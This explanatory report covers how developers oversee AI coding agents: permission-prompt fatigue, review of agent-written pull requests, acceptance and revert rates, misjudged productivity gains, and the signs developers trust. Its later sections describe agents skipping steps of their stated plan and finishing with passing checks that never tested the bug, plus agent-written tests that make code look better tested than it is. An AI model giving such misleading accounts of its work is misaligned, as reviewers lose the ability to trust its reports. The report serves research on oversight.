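Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed others about the findings. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't always notice their own habits. Separately, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, so some must consider themselves attentive without reading each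 request carefully.

The interviews contained evidence for both explanations. Some participants paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, while others approved requests because they were rushing to deliver something. One participant said that after repeatedly seeing similar requests, "I stopped caring". A tool that records only the approval click would treat all these people as equally willing to approve the next request.

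Unusual commands can help distinguish earned trust from fatigue. A developer whose trust rests on good experience might approve a familiar test command without reading it but still stop at a request to delete a folder, while a tired developer would probably approve both without reading. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which fits earned trust. Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands more often after many prompts, which fits fatigue better. The second result deserves more weight, despite the artificial setting, because it is based on what people did rather than what they believe they do.

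*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time and left 28 per cent fewer comments. The paper argues that habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer with growing trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That assumption is doubtful, since a developer with good reason to trust an agent should spend less time checking its work, and better code would also attract fewer comments. The drop in comments is a reason to check whether reviewers miss more faults, but it doesn't show that they do.

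*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 61 per cent of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Approving harmless actions this way can be reasonable, but about a fifth of all respondents often gave an agent access to passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

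Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve freely may be more likely to run into incidents, so awareness may not have made anyone less careful. But the result suggests that another warning would do little to make developers read approval prompts.

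### What developers want before they let go

The survey also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 per cent mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right or understanding the project. But 59 per cent asked for something a higher success rate alone would not provide. They wanted to see what the agent was doing and why (35 per cent), to limit what it could access or change (34 per cent), or to contain or undo its mistakes (19 per cent). Some answers fell into more than one group.

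These requests make sense even for someone who trusts the agent. An agent that works correctly 99 times out of 100 still fails once, and that failure does less harm if the developer can reverse it. Current practice lags behind these requests. Although 53 per cent of respondents restricted their agents' access, only 20 per cent kept or audited a record of the agents' actions. Without such a record, a developer who turns off approval prompts may have no easy way to find out later what she would have been asked to approve.

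The sample has limits. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Nearly two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States. The survey also left out people who had given up on agents, who might have asked for different things.

Many developers wanted the agent to stop at particular points, though they did not want to approve every step. About 65 per cent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when instructions were ambiguous. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Many requests need no clarification, so that rate isn't necessarily too low. But users pushed back after nearly half of their prompts, and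 an earlier question might have prevented some of those corrections.

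## Do reviewers catch the faults in agents' code?

A developer who lets an agent work without approval prompts can still read the finished code before it enters the project. This review is often the last chance to find a fault that the tests missed. Reviewers say they check agents' code more strictly than people's, but the difference in their review records is much smaller. At one company that doubled its output, about a third of changes ended up with no human review.

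### What a reviewer can see

A pull request shows which lines changed (the diff), a description of the change and usually whether the project's automated tests passed. From these, a reviewer can follow the new code's logic and spot some mistakes, such as a discount that applies twice. Problems that involve code outside the diff are harder to notice. If an online shop already has a function that validates discount codes and the agent writes another, the diff shows only the new one, so the reviewer has to know the project or search it to find the duplicate. The diff also can't show how the code will behave when hundreds of customers use it at once.

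A reviewer can ask a colleague why she wrote a change the way she did. When an agent wrote the change, its description may be fluent but wrong, and the person who submitted the change may not understand it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and analysed 158 answers that described AI-written pull requests as harder to approve than human-written ones. About 41 per cent of these answers mentioned missing project context, and 29 per cent mentioned code that looked right but wasn't.

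Reviewers can learn more by running the code, opening related files or writing a test, but all of these take time. Careful reviewers find faults in these ways or by reading the code, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected many patches that had passed their tests. How many faults reviewers catch in ordinary work depends on how often they take that care.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues recruited reviewers from open-source projects and through LinkedIn. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and ones generated mainly by AI, so both sets of answers come from the same people.

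| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

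For human-written code, 78 per cent of reviewers said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, making it the most common choice. For AI-written code, 58 per cent chose the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32 per cent chose the tool's reputation. The size of the change also mattered to more reviewers when the code was written by AI (58 per cent) than when it was written by a human (45 per cent). These reviewers seem to care more about whether a competent person was behind the code than whether the model was good.

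More of them also ran or inspected tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written code (65 per cent, against 52), but fewer considered tests enough to justify approval. Their caution is sensible if the agent wrote the tests, since the tests may contain the same misunderstanding of the request as the code. But a reviewer's own reasoning covers only the cases she thinks of. If she doesn't consider two customers redeeming the last discount at once, she will miss any fault in how the code handles it, however carefully she checks the other cases.

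Respondents reported using an average of 2.9 kinds of check on AI-written code and 3.0 on human-written code. Unclear responsibility for the code was about twice as common a reason to stop reviewing AI-written code, at 29 per cent against 15 per cent for human-written code. Missing tests and confusing logic stopped reviews about equally often for both. Respondents therefore described stricter standards for approving AI-written code and different checks, but not a longer inspection. Their answers are self-reported, and asking about human and AI authors side by side may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference.

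### Stricter about some changes than others

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also asked the same 239 people how likely they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
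| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles simultaneous events | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Whether reviewers would accept a change without an explanation depended more on the type of change than on who wrote it. Few would accept a security-sensitive change without one, even if a human wrote the code. The gap between human and AI authors was largest for reorganised code, where a reviewer has to rely on the claim that nothing else has changed. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the question about AI always came second and asked about *human* explanation.

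These priorities broadly fit the mistakes that agents make, but they have two weaknesses. First, a security flaw can appear in a change that nobody considers security-sensitive, such as one that displays a customer's name on a page. Second, about three-fifths of reviewers would readily accept AI-written tests, although weak tests make every later change harder to check. One respondent had started examining AI-written tests closely because they often missed important cases while making the code look well tested.

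Reviewers also decide which pull requests to read. About 65 per cent said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request with a vague, generic description, and 51 per cent said the same of a very large one that nobody had divided into parts. Choosing this way saves time, but it judges pull requests by their presentation, and an agent can write a clear description of a small change that is wrong.

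### What happens in experiments

Experimental results are less consistent than the survey's. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and found no clear effect on the decisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, reviewers miss more faults in complex code, which is also the hardest to get right.

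In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 students inspected and repaired AI-generated code. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance, but students in a laboratory are a poor guide to professionals who have many other pull requests to review.

In an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code with an assistant, not reviewing an agent's finished work, so the result can't be applied directly to pull requests. The other two experiments didn't repeat this one, since Singh and colleagues studied decisions to accept a revision and Tang and colleagues studied repair. The finding is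 still a reason to measure the security of reviewed code separately from the reviewer's confidence in it.

### What acceptance rates measure

Most research on agents' public pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset built from GitHub for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). The first version had 456,535 pull requests by five agents, collected up to 22 June 2025. The paper's main comparison is between 7,122 of these, from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and 6,628 pull requests that people wrote for the same projects.

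The table gives their acceptance rates. The second column leaves out pull requests that had been neither accepted nor rejected, which were presumably still open.

| Author | Accepted, of all | Accepted, of those decided | Median time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 82.7% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 2.4 hours |
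| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 17.2 hours |

Projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Codex's acceptance rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than people's, or about 7 points lower if undecided pull requests are left out. Other choices in the analysis make an even bigger difference. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which filtered a later version of AIDev differently, reported an acceptance rate of 68 per cent for Copilot, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reported 45 per cent. The ranking of agents also varies between studies. Codex leads in the table, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's pull requests were more likely to be merged than those of Copilot, Cursor or Devin, with no clear difference between Claude and Codex.

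How people use each agent probably explains part of the variation. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that maintainers assign a reported issue to Copilot, which then opens a pull request with its solution, whereas developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. A developer who dislikes what Codex has written can discard it before opening a pull request, so the failure never enters the dataset, while Copilot's failures are more likely to be recorded. An 18-minute median could also mean that many developers merged Codex's work after checking it elsewhere, or that they barely checked it.

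Acceptance rates also depend on the kind of task. Li and colleagues found that projects accepted 88.6 per cent of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5 per cent of people's. Agents did worst relative to people on features, bug fixes and performance. An agent that mostly writes documentation could therefore have a higher acceptance rate than one that writes better code.

Acceptance shows that someone was willing to merge the change, not that the code was correct or that anyone read it. A project may reject sound code because it doesn't want the feature, or accept faulty code because nobody noticed the fault. The acceptance rate would also rise if reviewers became careless.

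The data are also old. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests in the widely used subset of AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025. They include only work that carries some sign of an agent. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can switch these signs off, so some agents' work passes as human. Acceptance rates from AIDev help describe how projects handled visible agent contributions in early 2025, but they are weak evidence of how reliable agents are now.

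### Do people review agents' code more often?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16 per cent had some human participation. A maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, so the share that people looked at is probably higher than 16 per cent.

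The low figure seems to be due more to the projects than to the agents. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of those written by agents and 30.8 per cent of those written by humans. These similar rates suggest that reviewers don't give agents' code much more scrutiny, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

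On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2 per cent on people's pull requests. The researchers counted nearly all other human comments as human review, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even the human review category overstates how much evaluation took place.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides newer data on 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the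 rest. Longer changes would lower this number even if reviewers wrote just as many comments on each change. Still, the extra scrutiny that reviewers described in the survey is hard to see in either dataset.

### Twice the output and a flat revert rate

The most detailed record of reviewing under pressure comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

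The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Most of the drop in human review was in reviews with written comments, which fell from 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. Given the growth in pull requests, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many went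 without human review as before.

Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have undone much more of the new code if it had been breaking the product every day. But it is weak evidence that quality held up, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a month, of which 50 are faulty, and reverts 10. In a later month, it merges 2,000, of which 200 are faulty, and reverts 20 because busier staff notice a smaller share of the faults. The revert rate is 1 per cent in both months, although the share of faulty changes has doubled and customers have 180 unreverted faults instead of 40.

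Reverts also take time to appear. Output rose fastest in early 2026, so the study had only a few months to observe faults in much of the new code. A security hole or an awkward design could go unnoticed for much longer and is unlikely to lead to a quick revert.

The measure also doesn't trace each revert to the change it undid, so it doesn't show how often developers later undid AI-written changes. He et al. report that, after the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo earlier changes.

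The researchers therefore looked for repairs as well. After an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general rather than spending more of their time on repairs. The test is useful, but it would miss repairs by anyone else, and the bug fix might be unrelated to the earlier change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also rose by an estimated 2.6 times as people used AI more, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests. It isn't clear from the data whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

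One result suggests that reviewers take somewhat more care with AI-written changes. After adjusting for size, these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. They were about equally likely to get a human review. The extra attention was small compared with the overall fall in reviews with comments.

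### When nobody else reads the code

Many programmers have no one else review their code. Of the 527 researchers' accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected in 2025, 53 per cent mentioned running the AI-generated code, but only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent review by another person.

The figure for tests may be a little low, because the researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant an automated test. Respondents may also have left out checks they considered too obvious to mention. But other reviewers and test suites were rare enough that neither problem is likely to change the overall finding.

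Running a program reveals a crash, but it may not reveal a wrong answer. If an online shop charges twice for one order, a customer will complain. But a scientist who simulates something nobody can observe directly may not know what the correct result looks like, so a graph produced by a wrong formula can look believable. Some respondents looked at their graphs, which in such a case would make them more confident without revealing the fault.

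Experience made little difference to the checks people reported, but less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. These accounts cover AI tools in general, not only agents, and most respondents worked at American universities. Professional software teams usually have better tests and more reviewers, but a team that stops reading its agents' code loses part of that advantage.

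### Does scrutiny reach the changes that need it?

Reviewers' stated priorities are mostly sound. They want more explanation for security-sensitive code than for documentation, and they are wary of approving code only because it passes tests. Acting on those priorities is harder. In one experiment, complex code made developers more likely to accept mistakes, and the company that doubled its output coped partly by giving fewer changes a human review with comments. The evidence suggests that reviewers aim to scrutinize the right kinds of change but often don't examine them closely enough to find the faults.

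Making reviewers more suspicious of all AI-written code would not solve this, because they would block more good changes along with the faulty ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label by April 2026, so the label could hardly help reviewers decide which to read first.

Researchers still don't know how many faults reviewers miss. Acceptance rates, comment counts and reverts all depend on what people noticed, as does the approval rate for permission prompts. To measure this directly, researchers would have to put known faults into ordinary pull requests, without telling reviewers which requests contained them, and count how many faults the reviewers missed.

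## Can developers tell how much an agent has helped them?

Developers can't observe how long a task would have taken them without an agent, so they have to guess. In the best-known test of such guesses, which dates from early 2025, the guesses were badly wrong. The test didn't measure how well developers judged code.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they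 mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers' tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their completion times by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 per cent reduction, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

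The 19 per cent figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The setting was also unusual, because the developers already knew their projects well and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Some evidence suggested that AI slowed people down more on familiar kinds of work, and Becker and his co-authors warned that it might well speed up other developers. The models are also long out of date. The trial is now mainly useful as evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even after hours of using it.

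### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and explained why they considered them unreliable. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for returning developers and 4 per cent less for new ones. METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown.

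The table applies the results of both trials to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 46 min | – |
| Developers' belief afterwards, early 2025 | 48 min | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | 71 min | 61–83 min |
| Measured, returning developers, late 2025 | 49 min | 37–65 min |
| Measured, new developers, late 2025 | 58 min | 51–65 min |

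Both of the later intervals include no effect from AI. A bigger problem is that the trial probably left out many of the tasks on which AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

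Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, so it would save her 25 per cent of her time. If she keeps four of the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 11 hours with AI instead of 12, and the measured saving is only 8 per cent.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, this too would hide some of AI's benefit. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

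METR therefore thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than the figures suggest. That is plausible, especially since agents improved during 2025. But people's reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence of how much time it saves. The developers in the first trial also believed AI was saving them time, and some found that work took less effort with it, which is a good reason to like a tool even if it is slower.

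The follow-up doesn't settle whether developers still misjudge the effect, because METR did not report how the developers' own estimates compared with the measured times. The returning developers' 18 per cent saving is close to the 20 per cent they earlier believed they had saved, but they were using weaker models then, so the similarity doesn't show that their earlier belief was right.

### What people say they have gained

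In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, conducted between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher may spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive dashboard for a project that hardly needs one.

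METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have known about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean other people's estimates are too high. The survey can't confirm this, because nobody measured what respondents produced.

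There were other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

Published research shows a similar but smaller gap. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of how AI assistants affect developers' productivity. It found that 71 per cent of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55 per cent of those based on objective measures. The two sets of results often measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how far any one developer was wrong. Some of the gap may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees that AI has made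 her more productive could mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and many surveys don't distinguish between the two.

Developers sometimes underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which people who used GitHub Copilot to write a simple web server worked 56 per cent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 per cent. The task was small and self-contained, unlike those in METR's trial. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every developer's estimate would therefore be a mistake.

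Another of Lobentanzer's examples suggests that individual estimates may be unreliable even where a tool does save time. In a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes, 86.5 per cent thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved any. If developers are like these physicians, a manager would learn very little by asking a team which members had gained most from an agent.

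### Students who knew what they didn't understand

People seem to be better at judging how well they understand agent-written code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and extended it without the agent.

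Students who used the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements than those who used the chatbot, but they understood their code less well. When shown two equivalent pieces of code, they picked the one from their own program 59 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the chatbot group. They also rated their own understanding lower. Across all the students, these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Students' ratings of how easily they could extend the code accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they extended it.

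Part of the first correlation may reflect the difference between the groups, since the agent users had both lower ratings and lower scores. It doesn't establish that one agent user could tell she understood less than another. This is less of a concern for the second correlation, because the two groups did about equally well at extending their code. Neither correlation shows whether students rated themselves too high or too low, since the correlations would be the same if every student had overrated themselves by the same amount. The experiment also used one small task and an old model, GPT-4.1, so professionals working on large projects may judge themselves more or less accurately.

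People can probably judge their understanding of code more easily than the time an agent saved them, because they get direct evidence of their understanding. A student notices when she can't remember what a function does, but she can't observe how long she would have taken to write it herself. Although the students recognised the problem, most of those who had used the agent still preferred it to the chatbot. One said that he rarely reviewed its changes although he knew this would be "detrimental in the long run".

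### Misjudging speed is different from misjudging correctness

Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to fix the discount-code bug. The agent takes five minutes, and she spends another 40 reading the patch and correcting two mistakes. If she could have fixed the bug herself in 35 minutes, using the agent took ten minutes longer. She may remember only the agent's five minutes and think she saved half an hour, even though she judged the code very well. If she had merged the patch unread, she would have been right that the agent saved her time, but she would have trusted code that contained two mistakes.

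The developers in METR's 2025 trial seem to have been more like the careful reviewer. Those with usage data accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. Becker and colleagues found that the finished pull requests were of similar quality whether or not developers could use AI. The trial contains no sign that developers trusted the code too much, although people often cite it as evidence that they did. It did not test whether they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

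Misjudging how much time AI saves can affect a developer's decision about when to use it. The developers in METR's study could work by hand on any task, so they could have stopped using AI if they had known it was slowing them down. Yet in the screen recordings that METR analysed, they used it on about 84 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and his co-authors list over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown. A developer who overestimates the time an agent saves may give it too many tasks, even if she checks every line it writes.

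Developers can also believe that AI saves time while thinking its accuracy is poor. In the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, most productivity results were positive, but five of the eight results about the quality of the tools themselves were negative. This may help explain why so many developers use AI every day but say in surveys that they doubt its output.

### Why experience may not correct the error

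A developer who uses agents every day may still not know how much they help, because she does each task only once. After finishing a task with an agent, she can't redo it by hand without the benefit of what she learned the first time. If she does some tasks by hand and others with an agent, she will probably give the agent the ones that suit it, so she would learn little from comparing the times.

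Even a fair comparison would need more tasks than one developer can easily provide. METR's 16 developers did about 15 tasks each, and the interval for their combined results still ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time with AI. One developer running the same experiment on 15 tasks would get an interval about four times as wide on a logarithmic scale, from roughly a third less time to more than twice as much. She could not use that to decide whether to keep using the agent.

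The amount of work an agent appears to do is a poor guide to how much more a developer has got done. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. In weeks when an engineer's agents processed twice as much text as usual, the engineer saved only about 10 per cent more changes to the code. The extra activity was not necessarily wasted, because these engineers also used agents for research and planning, which a count of saved changes would miss.

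Agents also create some work that appears only after the developer has moved on, and much of the extra work falls to other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but reviews then took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, the firms' output rose by less than the gains in coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar gap between how much code developers write with AI and how much new software they release. A developer who says an agent saved her two hours may be right about her own time, but she hasn't counted the extra hour her reviewer spent or the day someone will later spend on a fault they both missed.

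What a developer learns about how much an agent helps her may soon be out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. But a developer who had worked out how much time Opus 4.6 saved her would have had to work it out again after switching to Fable 5.

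## What do developers base their trust on?

Developers rarely know whether an agent's code is correct when they decide whether to accept it, so they look for signs such as passing tests, a sensible plan or a second agent giving the same answer. A sign is useful only if it appears more often with correct code than with faulty code. For example, if an agent writes a clear, confident summary for 90% of its correct outputs and 90% of its faulty ones, accepting only outputs with such a summary leaves the same proportion of faulty code as accepting everything.

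### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants.

Participants described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, skimmed the output for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. The researchers reasonably regard these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. But some of the shortcuts are much safer than others. The interviews aren't enough to tell which, because nobody checked the participants' code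 and most participants gave agents fairly small tasks.

Relying on the plan saves the most reading. One participant said he looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what the agent did in between. But agents don't always follow the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix reported bugs. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left steps out or did them in the wrong order. Agents followed the plan more closely on bugs they fixed than on those they didn't, and less closely on a harder set of problems, so the plan is a less reliable guide to the agent's work when the task is difficult.

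These were older models following a generic plan, and an agent may stick more closely to a detailed plan it worked out with a developer. Reading such a plan is still useful for finding out whether the agent has misunderstood the request, but it can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the plan.

### Tests that could have failed

A passing test is better evidence than a plan, but only if the test would have failed with the bug still there. Suppose the online shop's agent changes how the checkout handles discount codes, then runs a test that checks whether the checkout page loads. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the change.

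Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks, then repeated each check on the original, buggy code and on the human fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46 per cent provided no evidence that the bug was fixed, though most of these can still show that a patch hasn't broken something else. In 23.8 per cent of ordinary runs, the agent finished with passing checks, none of which tested the bug. A developer who saw only that the checks had passed could not have told these runs from runs whose checks did test it.

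Passing a relevant test is a useful sign that a patch is correct, but it can leave a lot of doubt. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, and looked at the first test the agent passed. When that test came from the part of the test suite where the benchmark's hidden tests belonged, the patch went on to pass the hidden tests 72 per cent of the time. When it was another of the project's tests, or only a script the agent had written, the figure was 60 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because the relevant tests are easier to find on easier tasks.

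A developer can get better evidence by running the agent's new test on the old code. If it passes there too, it doesn't test the fix. If it fails on the old code and passes on the new, she knows that the change affected what the test checks, though the test may still miss other cases or be based on the agent's misreading of her request. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That may be true, but writing such tests could be as hard as reviewing the code.

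### Code that looks right

Skimming can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function. It works less well when a developer compares the agent's changes with the agent's own explanation, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably produce code and an explanation that match but are both wrong. One participant made this comparison and was satisfied when the two matched. Earlier experiments cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely on AI more whether or not it is right.

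Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 people build an application. All but one of those surveyed said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is less alarming than it sounds, since the same is probably true of code from human colleagues, and the figure doesn't show how often it happened. A more useful finding is that developers who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. The link is probably real, because careful readers should also be more likely to notice the bugs they had let through, which would make the link look weaker. But people who like to think of themselves as careful may have given flattering answers to both questions.

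Developers may also trust code because it runs. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) notes that people with little training may take the absence of errors as a sign that code is correct. This sign is almost useless for judging security, because an insecure program usually works normally for honest users.

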